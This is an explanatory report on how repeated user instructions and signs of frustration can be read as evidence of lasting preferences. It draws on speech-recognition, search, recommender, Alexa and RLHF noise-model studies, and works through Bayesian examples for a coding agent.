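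Most of the change was in timing. In earlier experiments by Oviatt's group, people took 12% longer to say something when repeating it after an error, and they paused 92% more often. When the system made errors on 6.5% of utterances, only timing changed. At an error rate of 20%, people also pronounced their consonants more distinctly and ended on a falling pitch. Their speech did not get reliably louder in these experiments.

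In the TOOT calls, corrections were louder than other turns on average, but people tended to become softer, slower and higher in pitch as they kept trying to correct the same error. These correlations were weak. Even so, rising loudness from one attempt to the next would be the wrong pattern to use for detecting repeated corrections.

Hyperarticulation probably explains only part of the spiral. TOOT misrecognised 43% of first corrections, 57% of second and 63% of third, which fits this explanation. But listeners did not hear more hyperarticulation in later attempts, and TOOT misrecognised most corrections that were not hyperarticulated. Some voices and place names are also harder to recognise than others, so users with those voices or requests are more likely to reach a third attempt. Oviatt and colleagues add that recognisers used each word to help predict its neighbours, so one mistake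 could cause others.

It is unclear how much of this applies to current speech recognition, so the error rates from the 1990s shouldn't be applied to modern assistants. Litman and colleagues cited evidence from 2005 that recognisers were becoming less vulnerable to hyperarticulation, and recognisers have improved a lot since then. Misrecognition still makes people repeat themselves. *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems* (2024) reports that users repeated or rephrased requests in about 15% of the voice-assistant interactions analysed, and links this to recognition errors. But that figure doesn't show whether a more careful second attempt is still harder to recognise than the first.

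The motive for hyperarticulating probably hasn't changed. Like other reactive repeats, a slow, emphatic "BOS-TON" is mainly a sign that the speaker feels misheard.

### Detecting frustration in text

Typed messages have no pitch or volume, so a detector has to rely on signs such as capitals, swearing, absolutes like "always" and "never", and unusually short replies. Swearing is the easiest to detect, and Claude Code is the best-known program that looks for it.

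According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic accidentally released the readable source code of Claude Code version 2.1.88 at the end of March 2026. One file, userPromptKeywords.ts, checks every message against a fixed list of words and phrases. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026) reproduces the list, which includes "wtf", "horrible", "awful", "screw this", "damn it" and stronger language.

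Anthropic has confirmed part of the list's purpose. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny, Claude Code's creator, calls the list one of the signals the company uses to judge whether people are having a good experience, and says the results appear on a dashboard. Rahat Chowdhury, a developer who read the code, also found a more detailed mood classification used only for Anthropic's employees. When an employee seemed frustrated, the program prompted them to share the transcript.

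The leak exposed the program that runs on users' computers but not what Anthropic does with the records afterwards, so it can't show whether Anthropic has ever used the flag to help select conversations for training. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product without users expecting it. These accounts also don't report how often the flag is right.

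A Slashdot commenter points out that the list would count "wtf! It is working!" as negative, along with a calm request to tidy up some "horrible" code. More importantly for repeated instructions, it would miss case A, because "DON'T ADD COMMENTS" contains none of the listed phrases. Neither does "You are wasting my time and my tokens", the complaint from the Cursor forum. The list can still be used to compare releases if it misses a similar share of frustrated users each time, but these gaps make it unsuitable for decisions about one particular user.

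Hernandez Caralt and colleagues measured how much a similar list misses. Their company's appointment system looked for profanity, insults and words for negative emotions. Compared with human judgements of the 555 conversations, the list had a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%. About a third of the conversations were frustrated, so the precision figure is based on only one or two detections. Levow had seen the same problem in the 1990s, when only about seven of her 7,752 utterances contained profanity.

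People can express frustration without angry words. In one of Hernandez Caralt's examples, a user can only come after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system ignores this and offers the next free slot. Language models that read the whole conversation detected such cases far better than keywords did. The best model, Llama-3.1-405B, had a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for frustrated and calm conversations) of 0.87, compared with 0.41 for the keyword list. GPT-4o caught 96% of the frustrated conversations, and 74% of those it flagged were frustrated. When the models saw only the user's last message, none scored above 0.75.

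Even the better detectors often misclassified repetition as frustration when a user calmly answered "no" to one proposed appointment after another. The human labels were also uncertain, because the three annotators agreed only moderately before they settled their differences.

Very short replies are even harder to interpret. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied follow-up calls between eye-clinic patients and an automated voice agent. About 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. Human listeners heard frustration in 39 one-word replies from 30 calls. Five AI models, given only the transcript of each reply, flagged three or four of them. In two calls, patients answered similar questions with the same words, "Some of the time", but listeners heard frustration in only one.

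Listening to the recording helped some models. When told to pay attention to how patients spoke, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated replies, but it also wrongly flagged 77 of the 278 calm ones. With a prompt that didn't mention delivery, it caught only four. A typed "no" carries no tone of voice, so the only additional evidence is the surrounding conversation. That context helped less here than in the appointment system. Giving the models up to six of the patient's previous turns raised the text version's accuracy by only about two percentage points, possibly because Michael and colleagues' models had to judge a single reply, whereas Hernandez Caralt's judged a whole conversation.

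Message length is also ambiguous. Krahmer's callers used about twice as many words after a problem, whereas frustrated patients may become curt. The models in the clinical study seem to have relied too much on length, because predicted frustration generally rose more steeply with word count than actual frustration did. A developer who cuts a long request down to "no comments" may be angry, or may be removing everything the agent could misread, like the TOOT callers who left out part of their request.

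Research on coding logs, such as that of Tang and colleagues, has focused more on what went wrong than on how users felt about it. Detecting frustration from messages alone would also miss users who simply leave. Baumann and colleagues inspected the 50 coding sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the two most common problems was users interrupting and ending the session before the agent produced anything useful.

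### Comparing users with their own habits

Capitals and swearing are weak evidence of escalation unless the agent knows how the user usually writes. Some developers swear often when nothing is wrong, and others follow Anthropic's advice to capitalise important rules from the start. For someone who is normally polite, "As I said, no comments" may be a sharper escalation than an expletive from a colleague who often swears.

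In the TOOT study, a personal baseline helped a rule-learning program identify corrections. With only the raw measurements of a turn, such as its pitch, loudness and length, the program misclassified 25.35% of turns, barely better than guessing from rejections. Adding the same measurements scaled against earlier speech reduced the error to 20.53%. Litman and colleagues conclude that corrections stand out by being higher, longer or louder than the speaker's other turns, not by passing a fixed threshold.

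People also seem to develop habits in typed requests. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated how people asked from what they asked for in 211,414 opening requests from WildChat. They followed 2,092 users who had at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. As these users gained experience, they phrased each new request more and more like their previous one. The trend was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's requests. The study measured habits such as giving bare commands or asking "Can you help me to…", not anger, but it suggests that regular users have a typical style and that a message can depart from it.

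A simple way to measure such a departure is to subtract the user's average from the new value and divide by the user's standard deviation, which is how much their messages typically vary. Suppose capitals make up 3% of the letters in one developer's messages on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A message entirely in capitals is 48.5 standard deviations above normal. For a colleague who often leaves caps lock on, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 45 points, the same message is only 1.1 standard deviations above normal.

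Absolutes such as "never" can change what an instruction means. If "don't add comments" becomes "never add comments", the developer may be venting, or may mean that the rule also applies to future work. A detector should therefore record the absolute separately instead of just adding it to a score for force.

Personal baselines have weaknesses too. A new user has no history, so the system can only compare the latest attempt with earlier ones in the same session. And someone whose agent has ignored them for weeks may now write angrily all the time, which would make their frustration look normal. Calculating the baseline only from sessions where the agent did what the user asked would reduce this problem.

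## What repeated actions reveal in recommendation and search logs

Recommendation systems learned from repeated behaviour long before people gave instructions to chatbots. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) used viewing records from about 300,000 set-top boxes to recommend television shows. The researchers had no ratings, so they had to infer what people liked from the shows those people watched.

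Their solution was to separate two things that a count of viewings mixes together. The preference, p, is 1 if the user has watched the show and 0 if not. The confidence, c, is how far the system should trust that value, and it grows with the number of viewings, r:

c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows, and Hu and colleagues found that 40 worked well. With that value, one viewing gives a preference of 1 with a confidence of 41, and three viewings raise the confidence to 121 without changing the preference. A show the user has never watched gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of only 1, because the user may not know it exists.

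The model represents each user by a list of numbers, x, and each show by another, y. It predicts the user's preference by multiplying the two lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results (x·y). Training looks for the lists that make this total as small as possible:

Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

The first sum covers every pairing of a user with a show. The part after λ keeps the numbers small, which stops the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for a show that the user has watched. The squared error is 0.16, and multiplying it by the confidence gives a penalty of 6.56 after one viewing and 19.36 after three. The penalty is about three times as large after three viewings, but the correct prediction is 1 in both cases. The model therefore treats three viewings as stronger evidence that the user likes the show, not as a sign that they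 like it three times as much. As Hu and colleagues point out, people may watch their favourite film once and a fairly good series every week.

All this assumes that a recurring event is more likely to reflect taste than a single one, which could have many other causes. But a viewer may choose a channel once and leave the television on, so Hu and colleagues reduced the weight of shows that followed one another on the same channel. The third show counted for half its normal value and the fifth for about 2%.

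To test the model, they ranked all the shows for each user and checked how high the list placed the shows that the user watched the following week, leaving out any the user had seen in the previous four weeks. A perfect ranking would put those shows close to 0%, the top of the list, and a random one would put them at 50% on average. A model that treated the counts as preferences scored 13.40%. Using only the yes-or-no preference improved this to 10.49%, and adding confidence improved it to 8.56%.

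Repeat viewings may have contributed little to that last improvement. Some counts ran into the hundreds, often because a recorder was taping the same programme for hours a day, so the experiments calculated confidence from the logarithm of the count. With the settings Hu and colleagues report, three viewings give at most 6% more confidence than one. The benefit probably came mainly from assigning much more confidence to watched shows than to unwatched ones.

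### The same search, minutes or weeks later

In web search, a quick repeat tends to mean that the first attempt failed. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) describes someone who searches for "greenfield, mn accident", reads a result for 36 seconds, then searches for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota". The click looked like a success, but the page was about a different accident that had happened two years earlier.

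Hassan and colleagues took a week of logs from a commercial search engine and compared each query with the next one the same person typed. They treated a click on a result as a rough sign of satisfaction if it kept the user away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. The table shows how common these clicks were after the first query, relative to the average for all pairs.

| Time until the next query | No important word in common | At least one in common |
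|---|---|---|
| Five minutes or less | 20% above average | 30% below average |
| More than five minutes | 1% below average | 40% above average |

A similar query within five minutes was a sign that the first search had gone badly, but a later one was a sign that it had gone well. Someone who finds what they want under "christmas crafts for kids" may well come back later to search for "easy snowman christmas crafts".

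Clicks are an unreliable measure of satisfaction, so Hassan and colleagues also had people judge about 6,000 pairs of queries. At least three judges reviewed each session and voted on whether the first query had satisfied the user. A rule that counted any click as success matched their verdicts 39% of the time, and one that required a 30-second click matched 56%. A model that ignored clicks and used only the next query reached 79%, and a model that used both reached 84%. These figures imply that roughly 60% of the sampled queries had failed, so always guessing failure would have beaten both click rules.

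When the model that used only the next query predicted a failure, it was right 98% of the time, but it found only 68% of the failures, partly because some people give up without trying again. The judges could also see the next query and may have relied on the same clue as the model, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Quick, similar queries also sometimes follow successful searches. Someone looking up the heights of several celebrities will type "how tall is" many times and be satisfied with each answer.

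Searchers' own ratings avoid the problem with the judges. In 7,628 search tasks that 218 people rated themselves, 90% of those with a single query succeeded, compared with 71% of those with five. Several attempts are therefore a sign of difficulty, though most five-query tasks still succeeded. Successive queries were more alike in failed tasks, where people tended to keep rewording the same request. People who succeeded had often picked up a new term from a page they had just read.

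Repeats after longer gaps differ from quick repeats. In *Information Re-Retrieval*, Teevan, Adar and colleagues (2007) studied 13,060 queries that 114 Yahoo users made over periods of up to a year. A third were exact repeats of a query by the same user, while only 7% had been typed by more than one user. In about 40% of all queries, the user clicked a result that they also clicked in another search, which Teevan and colleagues call re-finding.

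People who repeated a query exactly clicked on a previously chosen result 87% of the time. This fell to 64% when they repeated the query within an hour, and Teevan and colleagues suggest that these people were probably looking for something new. The chance of a repeat click rose as the gap grew to a day or two, then slowly declined.

Repetition also made behaviour easier to predict, as Hu and colleagues would expect. When users repeated a search they had made once before, and had clicked only one result that time, they clicked the same result again 87% of the time. If they had done this twice before, the figure was 96%.

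A search engine that treated re-finding as a complaint and changed the results could slow users down. The median time before a user clicked on a result again was 6 seconds when it was in the same place and 26 seconds when it had moved. Searches whose results change a lot may be harder for other reasons, so the move might not account for the whole difference.

Repeated queries in these logs often reflect a lasting need more than a preference. Many were shortcuts to a bank, an email service or a news site, and someone who looks up their bank every week does not necessarily like it. People may also express a lasting need in different words each time. In a separate test, Teevan and colleagues asked 119 volunteers to recall a query they had typed, usually within the previous three hours, and 30% got it wrong.

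Neither study covers the exact situation in case A. Hassan and colleagues excluded identical consecutive queries, and Teevan and colleagues merged identical queries less than 30 minutes apart because most were probably page refreshes or uses of the back button. The evidence that quick repeats signal failure therefore comes from reworded queries. Relying on reworded queries makes sense for search, because typing the same words again usually brings up the same results. A language model may answer the same words differently, so its users have more reason to repeat them.

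### Passing and lasting interests

Many recommenders keep separate estimates of what a user generally likes and what they want at the moment. *Time Matters* (2025) describes long-term interest as personal taste, which is fairly stable and visible in a user's whole history. Short-term interest shows in recent behaviour and changes often, for instance when a new product comes out.

*SLSREC* (2026) models a user's long-term interest from how their interests develop from one session to the next, and their short-term interest from their latest interactions. If a coding agent divided instructions this way, the three messages in case A would mainly affect its view of the current session, while case B would affect its view of the developer's lasting tastes. Both results would be sensible, but the method would also treat a single "from now on, no comments" as short-term interest.

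Separating the two seems to help even in large, recent models. *Don't Waste It* (2025) tests this in recommenders that generate a user's next choices one after another, much as a language model generates words. Different parts of the model's output layer specialise in nearer and more distant choices. After training on the next four items, these models predicted four items ahead better than a standard model did, and their advantage grew at eight. They were slightly worse at predicting the very next item. At the largest size tested, making the standard model larger no longer improved it, but separating the interests still produced a significant gain.

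Language agents can use a similar division, with one vector for a user's lasting tastes and another for the current session. But recommenders have an advantage in learning it, because they can check a prediction about next month against what the user freely chooses then, and they have billions of such choices to learn from.

### Whether people come back

A long session may reflect habitual scrolling rather than value to the user. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose judging value by when users return instead. The title refers to a psychological distinction between fast, impulsive decisions (System 1) and slow, deliberate ones (System 2). Agarwal and colleagues assume that "moreish" content, which is hard to stop consuming, keeps bringing people back for only a short time, while useful content does so for longer.

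They express this as a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The rate at which a user visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′))]

Here μ is the user's basic rate of visiting, and the sum covers all their earlier visits, each at a time t′. The values α₁ and α₂, which depend on what the user saw, are the average numbers of further visits that a session directly triggers through impulse and through usefulness, respectively. The values β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly each effect fades, and β₁ is always larger.

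Suppose β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, as in most of the paper's simulations, and time is in days. A moreish session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful session has the reverse. Each triggers half a further visit on average, so we can distinguish them by the timing of returns but not by the total number. Immediately afterwards, the moreish session raises the user's rate by 1.7 visits a day and the useful one raises it by 0.8. A day later, the increases are 0.07 and 0.15.

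Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits and content will reveal both effects. The effects must fade at different rates, or they can't be told apart. What the system shows must also not depend on when the user visited before, and real recommenders often break this condition because they adapt to each user's history. The experiments used only simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people keep returning to something that does them no good.

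Commercial systems use simpler measures. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender that combines two predictions about each podcast, album or playlist. "Clickiness" is the chance that a listener will try the item, and "stickiness" depends on how many of the next 60 days they will return to it. These returns resemble repeated instructions more than visits to the service as a whole do, because the listener comes back to the same item.

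Pinterest users save images called Pins and can return to them later. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) found that opening a saved Pin was more strongly associated with activity over the next month than scrolling past it. They then trained Pinterest's ranking system to favour Pins that people were likely to save and revisit. In a two-month experiment with 24 million users, this increased the number of active users by 0.1%.

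That experiment can't show that deliberate returns made the difference, because the training data also counted scrolling past a Pin on the day of saving it, which was nearly three times as common as opening it within a week. Jiang and colleagues also caution that people who return quickly may be more active to begin with.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. This change seemed more likely when a user clicked more than usual in a day, but people who see more Pins also have more chances to click. When the researchers divided clicks by Pins seen, a higher rate than usual for that user was a sign that the change was less likely.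 More saves than usual were a good sign whether measured by count or by rate.

Repeated instructions need the same correction. A developer who asks for 50 functions in a week has more occasions to say "don't add comments" than one who asks for two, so three repeats from the first developer may be weaker evidence than two from the second. The Pinterest results are only correlations, though, and the model behind them predicted only modestly better than guessing, scoring between 0.65 and 0.70 where guessing scores 0.5.

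### How Alexa learned from failed requests

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon used repeated requests to teach Alexa to correct the ones it often got wrong. This doesn't require knowing anything about a user's tastes. When Alexa heard "play maj and dragons", it couldn't find the artist. Some users gave up, some asked for something else, and some tried again until Alexa heard "play imagine dragons". The same correction appeared in many people's logs.

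The system collected three months of anonymised requests from millions of Alexa customers. It grouped a customer's requests into a session if they were no more than 45 seconds apart, and replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, such as a request to play a particular album. It marked a session as a failure if the user interrupted with a word like "stop" or gave up after Alexa couldn't handle the request, and as a success otherwise.

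These chains of attempts form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. For any request, the system can calculate the chance that users who start there will eventually succeed with some other request:

chance of succeeding with B after starting at A = (chance that B succeeds at once) × (expected number of times users reach B from A)

In a small example, people are trying to play the album "Despicable Me". Alexa's first, incorrect interpretation is followed once by the same interpretation, once by each of two others, and once by failure, so each outcome has a probability of 1/4. Repeating the same interpretation only delays the outcome, so users eventually fail a third of the time and move on to another attempt two thirds of the time. Those attempts end in a successful request for the album, so the correct request scores 2/3 and the original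 scores 0. Alexa therefore learns to replace the original request with the correct one. If the original had scored highest, Alexa would have left it unchanged.

Human annotators judged 93.4% of a sample of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. In a live experiment lasting more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of failed requests by over 30%. Three months after launch, 11.8 rewrites significantly improved on the original request for every one that made things worse.

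The rewrites contain no information about individual preferences. Alexa looks up the transcribed request and applies the same correction for everyone, whether or not they have asked for Imagine Dragons before. One rewrite changes "don't ever play that song again" to "thumbs down this song". The user is expressing a lasting dislike, but the rewrite only turns it into a command that Alexa can process, so some other part of the system has to record who disliked the song.

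Some of Alexa's bad rewrites came from users who had switched to a different request. For example, Alexa learned to replace "play carter five by lil wayne" with a request for "carter four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that when a request keeps failing for a while, users ask for something similar instead. The last request in a chain can therefore be what users settled for. A coding agent would make the same mistake if it saw a developer give up complaining about comments and concluded that the developer now wanted comments.

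Once Alexa corrects "maj and dragons" automatically, users stop correcting it themselves, so the logs no longer contain the evidence that justified the rewrite. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) describes how ignoring the rewrites' effect on the logs causes errors in both directions over time. Its solution accounts for how well each rewrite performs after Alexa starts using it. The paper reports up to a 31% relative reduction in failures and faster adaptation when customers' preferences change.

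### From viewings to instructions

Applying Hu and colleagues' formula to message counts would give cases A and B the same confidence, 121. But a viewer who watches a show for the third time has already enjoyed it twice and could have watched something else, whereas the developer in case A is retrying a failed request.

The correction for televisions left on suggests it would be better to count only the occasions when the person made a fresh choice. Case A has one, giving a confidence of 41, and case B has three, giving 121. The exact values mean little here, since Hu and colleagues chose the factor of 40 to suit television viewers, but case B now counts as the stronger evidence.

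Separating preference from confidence also makes sense for instructions. When a developer says "don't add comments" for the third time, the agent can be surer that they don't want new comments, but it has no more reason than before to delete the old ones.

The five-minute rule from web search is harder to apply to coding agents. Search results appear almost immediately, while an agent can take minutes to produce something the developer can judge. Checking whether the developer accepted the last piece of work before repeating the instruction would probably work better than relying on elapsed time.

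The most important difference is that a viewer who likes a recommended series watches more of it, while a developer whose agent leaves out comments as instructed has no reason to repeat the instruction. If the agent became less confident in the rule whenever the developer stopped repeating it, following the rule would eventually lead the agent to drop it. The agent would start adding comments again, and the developer would complain again. To find out whether the preference still holds, the agent could instead check whether the developer leaves the code uncommented or starts adding comments by hand.

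## How much evidence a repeat adds

When a user repeats an instruction, an agent should usually become more confident about what the user wants. To work out how much more confident, it needs a model of how people's wishes lead to their messages and choices, including how often people make mistakes. Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences have developed several such models, because the people who compare responses make errors, disagree with each other and change their answers.

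### Models of noisy judgement

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score, R, and the chance that someone prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Under the model, people therefore make most of their mistakes when the scores are close.

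A more general model describes a "Boltzmann-rational" chooser, who picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's score. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Bradley-Terry is the special case where β is 1. According to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), the model also describes a person who settles for an option that is good enough, so a low β doesn't necessarily mean that someone is careless.

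β is hard to learn from choices alone. Someone with a β of 2 and a score difference of 1 behaves exactly like someone with a β of 1 and a score difference of 2, so a strong preference looks the same as reliable choosing. Many systems fix β in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that a robot can draw poor conclusions about what a person wants if it assumes the wrong β.

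The simplest model assumes that a fixed share of labels, ε, point the wrong way at random, however easy the comparison was. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, has a version that corrects for such flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, as

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

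Here L is the ordinary loss for the recorded label, and L′ is the loss for the opposite label. Suppose ε is 0.2, so 80% of labels are correct, and write C for the loss on the true label and W for the loss on the wrong one. A correct label contributes (0.8C − 0.2W)/0.6, and a flipped label contributes (0.8W − 0.2C)/0.6. On average the W terms cancel, leaving C, so the flips no longer bias the training. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, and nothing can be learned from any amount of data. According to the guide, most real annotation has a flip rate between 5% and 20%.

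Asking the same person twice is one way to estimate ε. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where only one response in each pair drew on memories about the person. Three days later, ten participants repeated some comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If each answer is independently wrong with probability ε, two answers agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 0.68 when ε is 0.2. That is at the top of the guide's range, although some participants may have changed their minds, which this calculation counts as error.

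Agreement was 73.9% when the person had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Such a gap is expected under Bradley-Terry but not under uniform random flips, although with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

### Error and taste

Annotator noise is variation in preference labels that doesn't reflect a difference in what people prefer. Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they have different tastes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreements that come from inattention or unclear guidelines, but recording and studying those that come from people's beliefs and experiences.

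How much people disagree also depends on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one of them called a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a similar pattern in a 2023 benchmark, where people agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.

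Repeat ratings can separate error from taste, which these figures don't do. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed only weakly with each other, at 0.373 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet when they saw a pair again much later, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of their own first rating. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from stable differences in how people judge. But one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and judging similarity isn't the same as stating a preference.

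Averaging reduces random error. If each answer is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 6% of the time. But suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and none of them makes a mistake. More data will only make the estimate of that 60% more precise. Fitted to those choices, Bradley-Terry gives short answers a lead of 0.41, the same as if every user had the same mild preference for them. Training a model on that score discards the fact that 40% of users consistently want something else. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even methods designed for diverse preferences can lose this information if they end by selecting a single target.

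Averaging also doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Annotators who were less consistent than the median gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The paper leaves open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

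Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at 44 cases in another dataset, PRISM, in which one person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference but answered because someone had asked. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

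Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these cases need different remedies, even if a more elaborate noise model, with separate parameters for each person and question, could account for them all. For instance, researchers should discard or discount a non-attitude, but may need to ask a better question when a preference is constructed. Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also suggest that the pattern of errors matters. The paper's method, which gives less weight to doubtful labels, reduced DPO's relative error by 0.25 when label flips were random, but by 0.14 when they depended on features of the responses.

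Unprompted instructions are less likely to be non-attitudes. Nobody asked the developer in case A for an opinion about comments, so there is little doubt that they want this code without them. A noise model would treat the three messages as three labels. With ε at 0.2, each message is four times as likely if the developer wants no comments as if they don't, and three independent ones are 64 times as likely. But this only adds confidence that the developer wants no comments in this code, which was already in little doubt. Before it stores a rule, the agent needs to know whether the wish will last.

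### One failure, several messages

Multiplying 4 by itself three times also assumed that the messages were independent. Robotics researchers have made the same assumption about people who push a robot's arm to correct its movements. If each correction depends only on the person's goal, then

P(all corrections | goal) = P(first | goal) × P(second | goal) × …

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how a robot can misread a person by interpreting related corrections separately. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which also brings the arms closer together and squeezes the bag, and then adjusts the other arm. If the robot interprets the first push on its own, it will conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed.

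Li and colleagues score the whole sequence instead. For each possible goal, they add up how good the robot's planned movement would be after each corrective push, giving less weight to earlier ones, and subtract the person's effort. They then compare this total with the best total a person with that goal could have achieved, so a goal that would have made some of the pushes unnecessary scores badly. In their experiments, people conveyed their goals best to the robot that used this method.

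The pushes give the robot more information together than separately. In case A, the messages give the agent less information together than separately, because the same failure prompted both complaints.

### Cases A and B in numbers

The probabilities in this calculation are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose that after hearing "don't add comments" once, the agent puts the probability of a durable preference at 0.3. The table shows how likely the developer is to repeat the instruction in two situations.

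| Event | If the wish is durable | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat in the same session, after a failure | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 |
| Restatement in a new session | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, so it measures how many times more probable the event is under one explanation than under the other. The repeat in the same session has a ratio close to 1 because most people will object when an agent ignores them, even if they only care about the current task. A repeat the next week is stronger evidence of a durable preference because a developer whose wish was temporary has much less reason to bring it up again.

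To update its estimate, the agent converts the probability into odds, which are the chance that the wish is durable divided by the chance that it isn't. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. It then multiplies the odds by the ratio for each repeat. The first message is already included in the starting odds, so each case has two repeats:

Case A: 0.43 × 1.125 × 1.125 ≈ 0.54, a probability of about 0.35

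Case B: 0.43 × 6 × 6 ≈ 15.4, a probability of about 0.94

If the agent treated every repeat as if it came from a new session, it would reach 0.94 in case A as well. It would then be almost certain that the user has a lasting preference, based on ten minutes of repeats prompted by its own mistakes.

Even 0.35 may be slightly too high, because the calculation still treats the two complaints in case A as separate evidence. If anyone who complained once about this failure would always complain again, the second complaint adds no evidence, and the probability is 0.33.

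The same complaints can be strong evidence that the agent failed to follow the instruction, even though they reveal very little about what the developer will want next week. With these numbers, the developer has an 83% chance of repeating the instruction after a failure. If the chance is 5% when the agent has complied, a repeat is about 17 times as likely after a failure as after a success.

Changing the inputs one at a time shows what the results depend on:

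| Change | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Starting probability of 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Starting probability of 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| People with temporary wishes repeat after a failure with probability 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| People with temporary wishes restate them in a new session with probability 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

In case A, the probability that the instruction is durable stays close to its starting value unless people with temporary wishes are much more likely to let a failure pass without complaint. A good estimate of how often such instructions turn out to be durable would therefore help more than a careful count of complaints. In case B, the probability depends mainly on how often a temporary wish comes up again by coincidence.

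Repeats in different sessions can share a cause too. Perhaps the developer spent the whole two weeks preparing code for the same set of slides. Suppose a person with a temporary wish has already repeated it once and has a 0.5 chance of repeating it again. The third remark then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and case B ends at 0.76.

It would take about 15 complaints in one session to match a single restatement in a new session, even if each complaint counted as separate evidence. The wording of one message can matter more than either kind of repetition. Suppose 30% of developers with a durable preference would say "in any of my code", compared with 2% of those without one. That likelihood ratio of 15 raises the probability of a durable preference from 0.3 to 0.87 without any repetition. Capitals would add much less if ignored developers are about equally likely to use them whether or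 not their preference is durable.

The agent always has to estimate how likely the event would be if the wish were temporary. For instance, when a developer objects because the agent broke a month-old rule, the objection is a reaction to a failure, as in case A, but the ratio could be as high as in case B.

### When the user stops repeating

Suppose the agent stores the rule after case B and follows it from then on, and the developer stops mentioning comments. An agent that kept using the old probabilities would expect a restatement in 60% of sessions if the preference were durable and 10% if it were not. A silent session would have a probability of 0.4 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so each one would multiply the odds that the preference is durable by 0.44. After four sessions of following the rule, the agent's estimate would have fallen from 0.94 to 0.38, and after ten it would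 be below 0.01.

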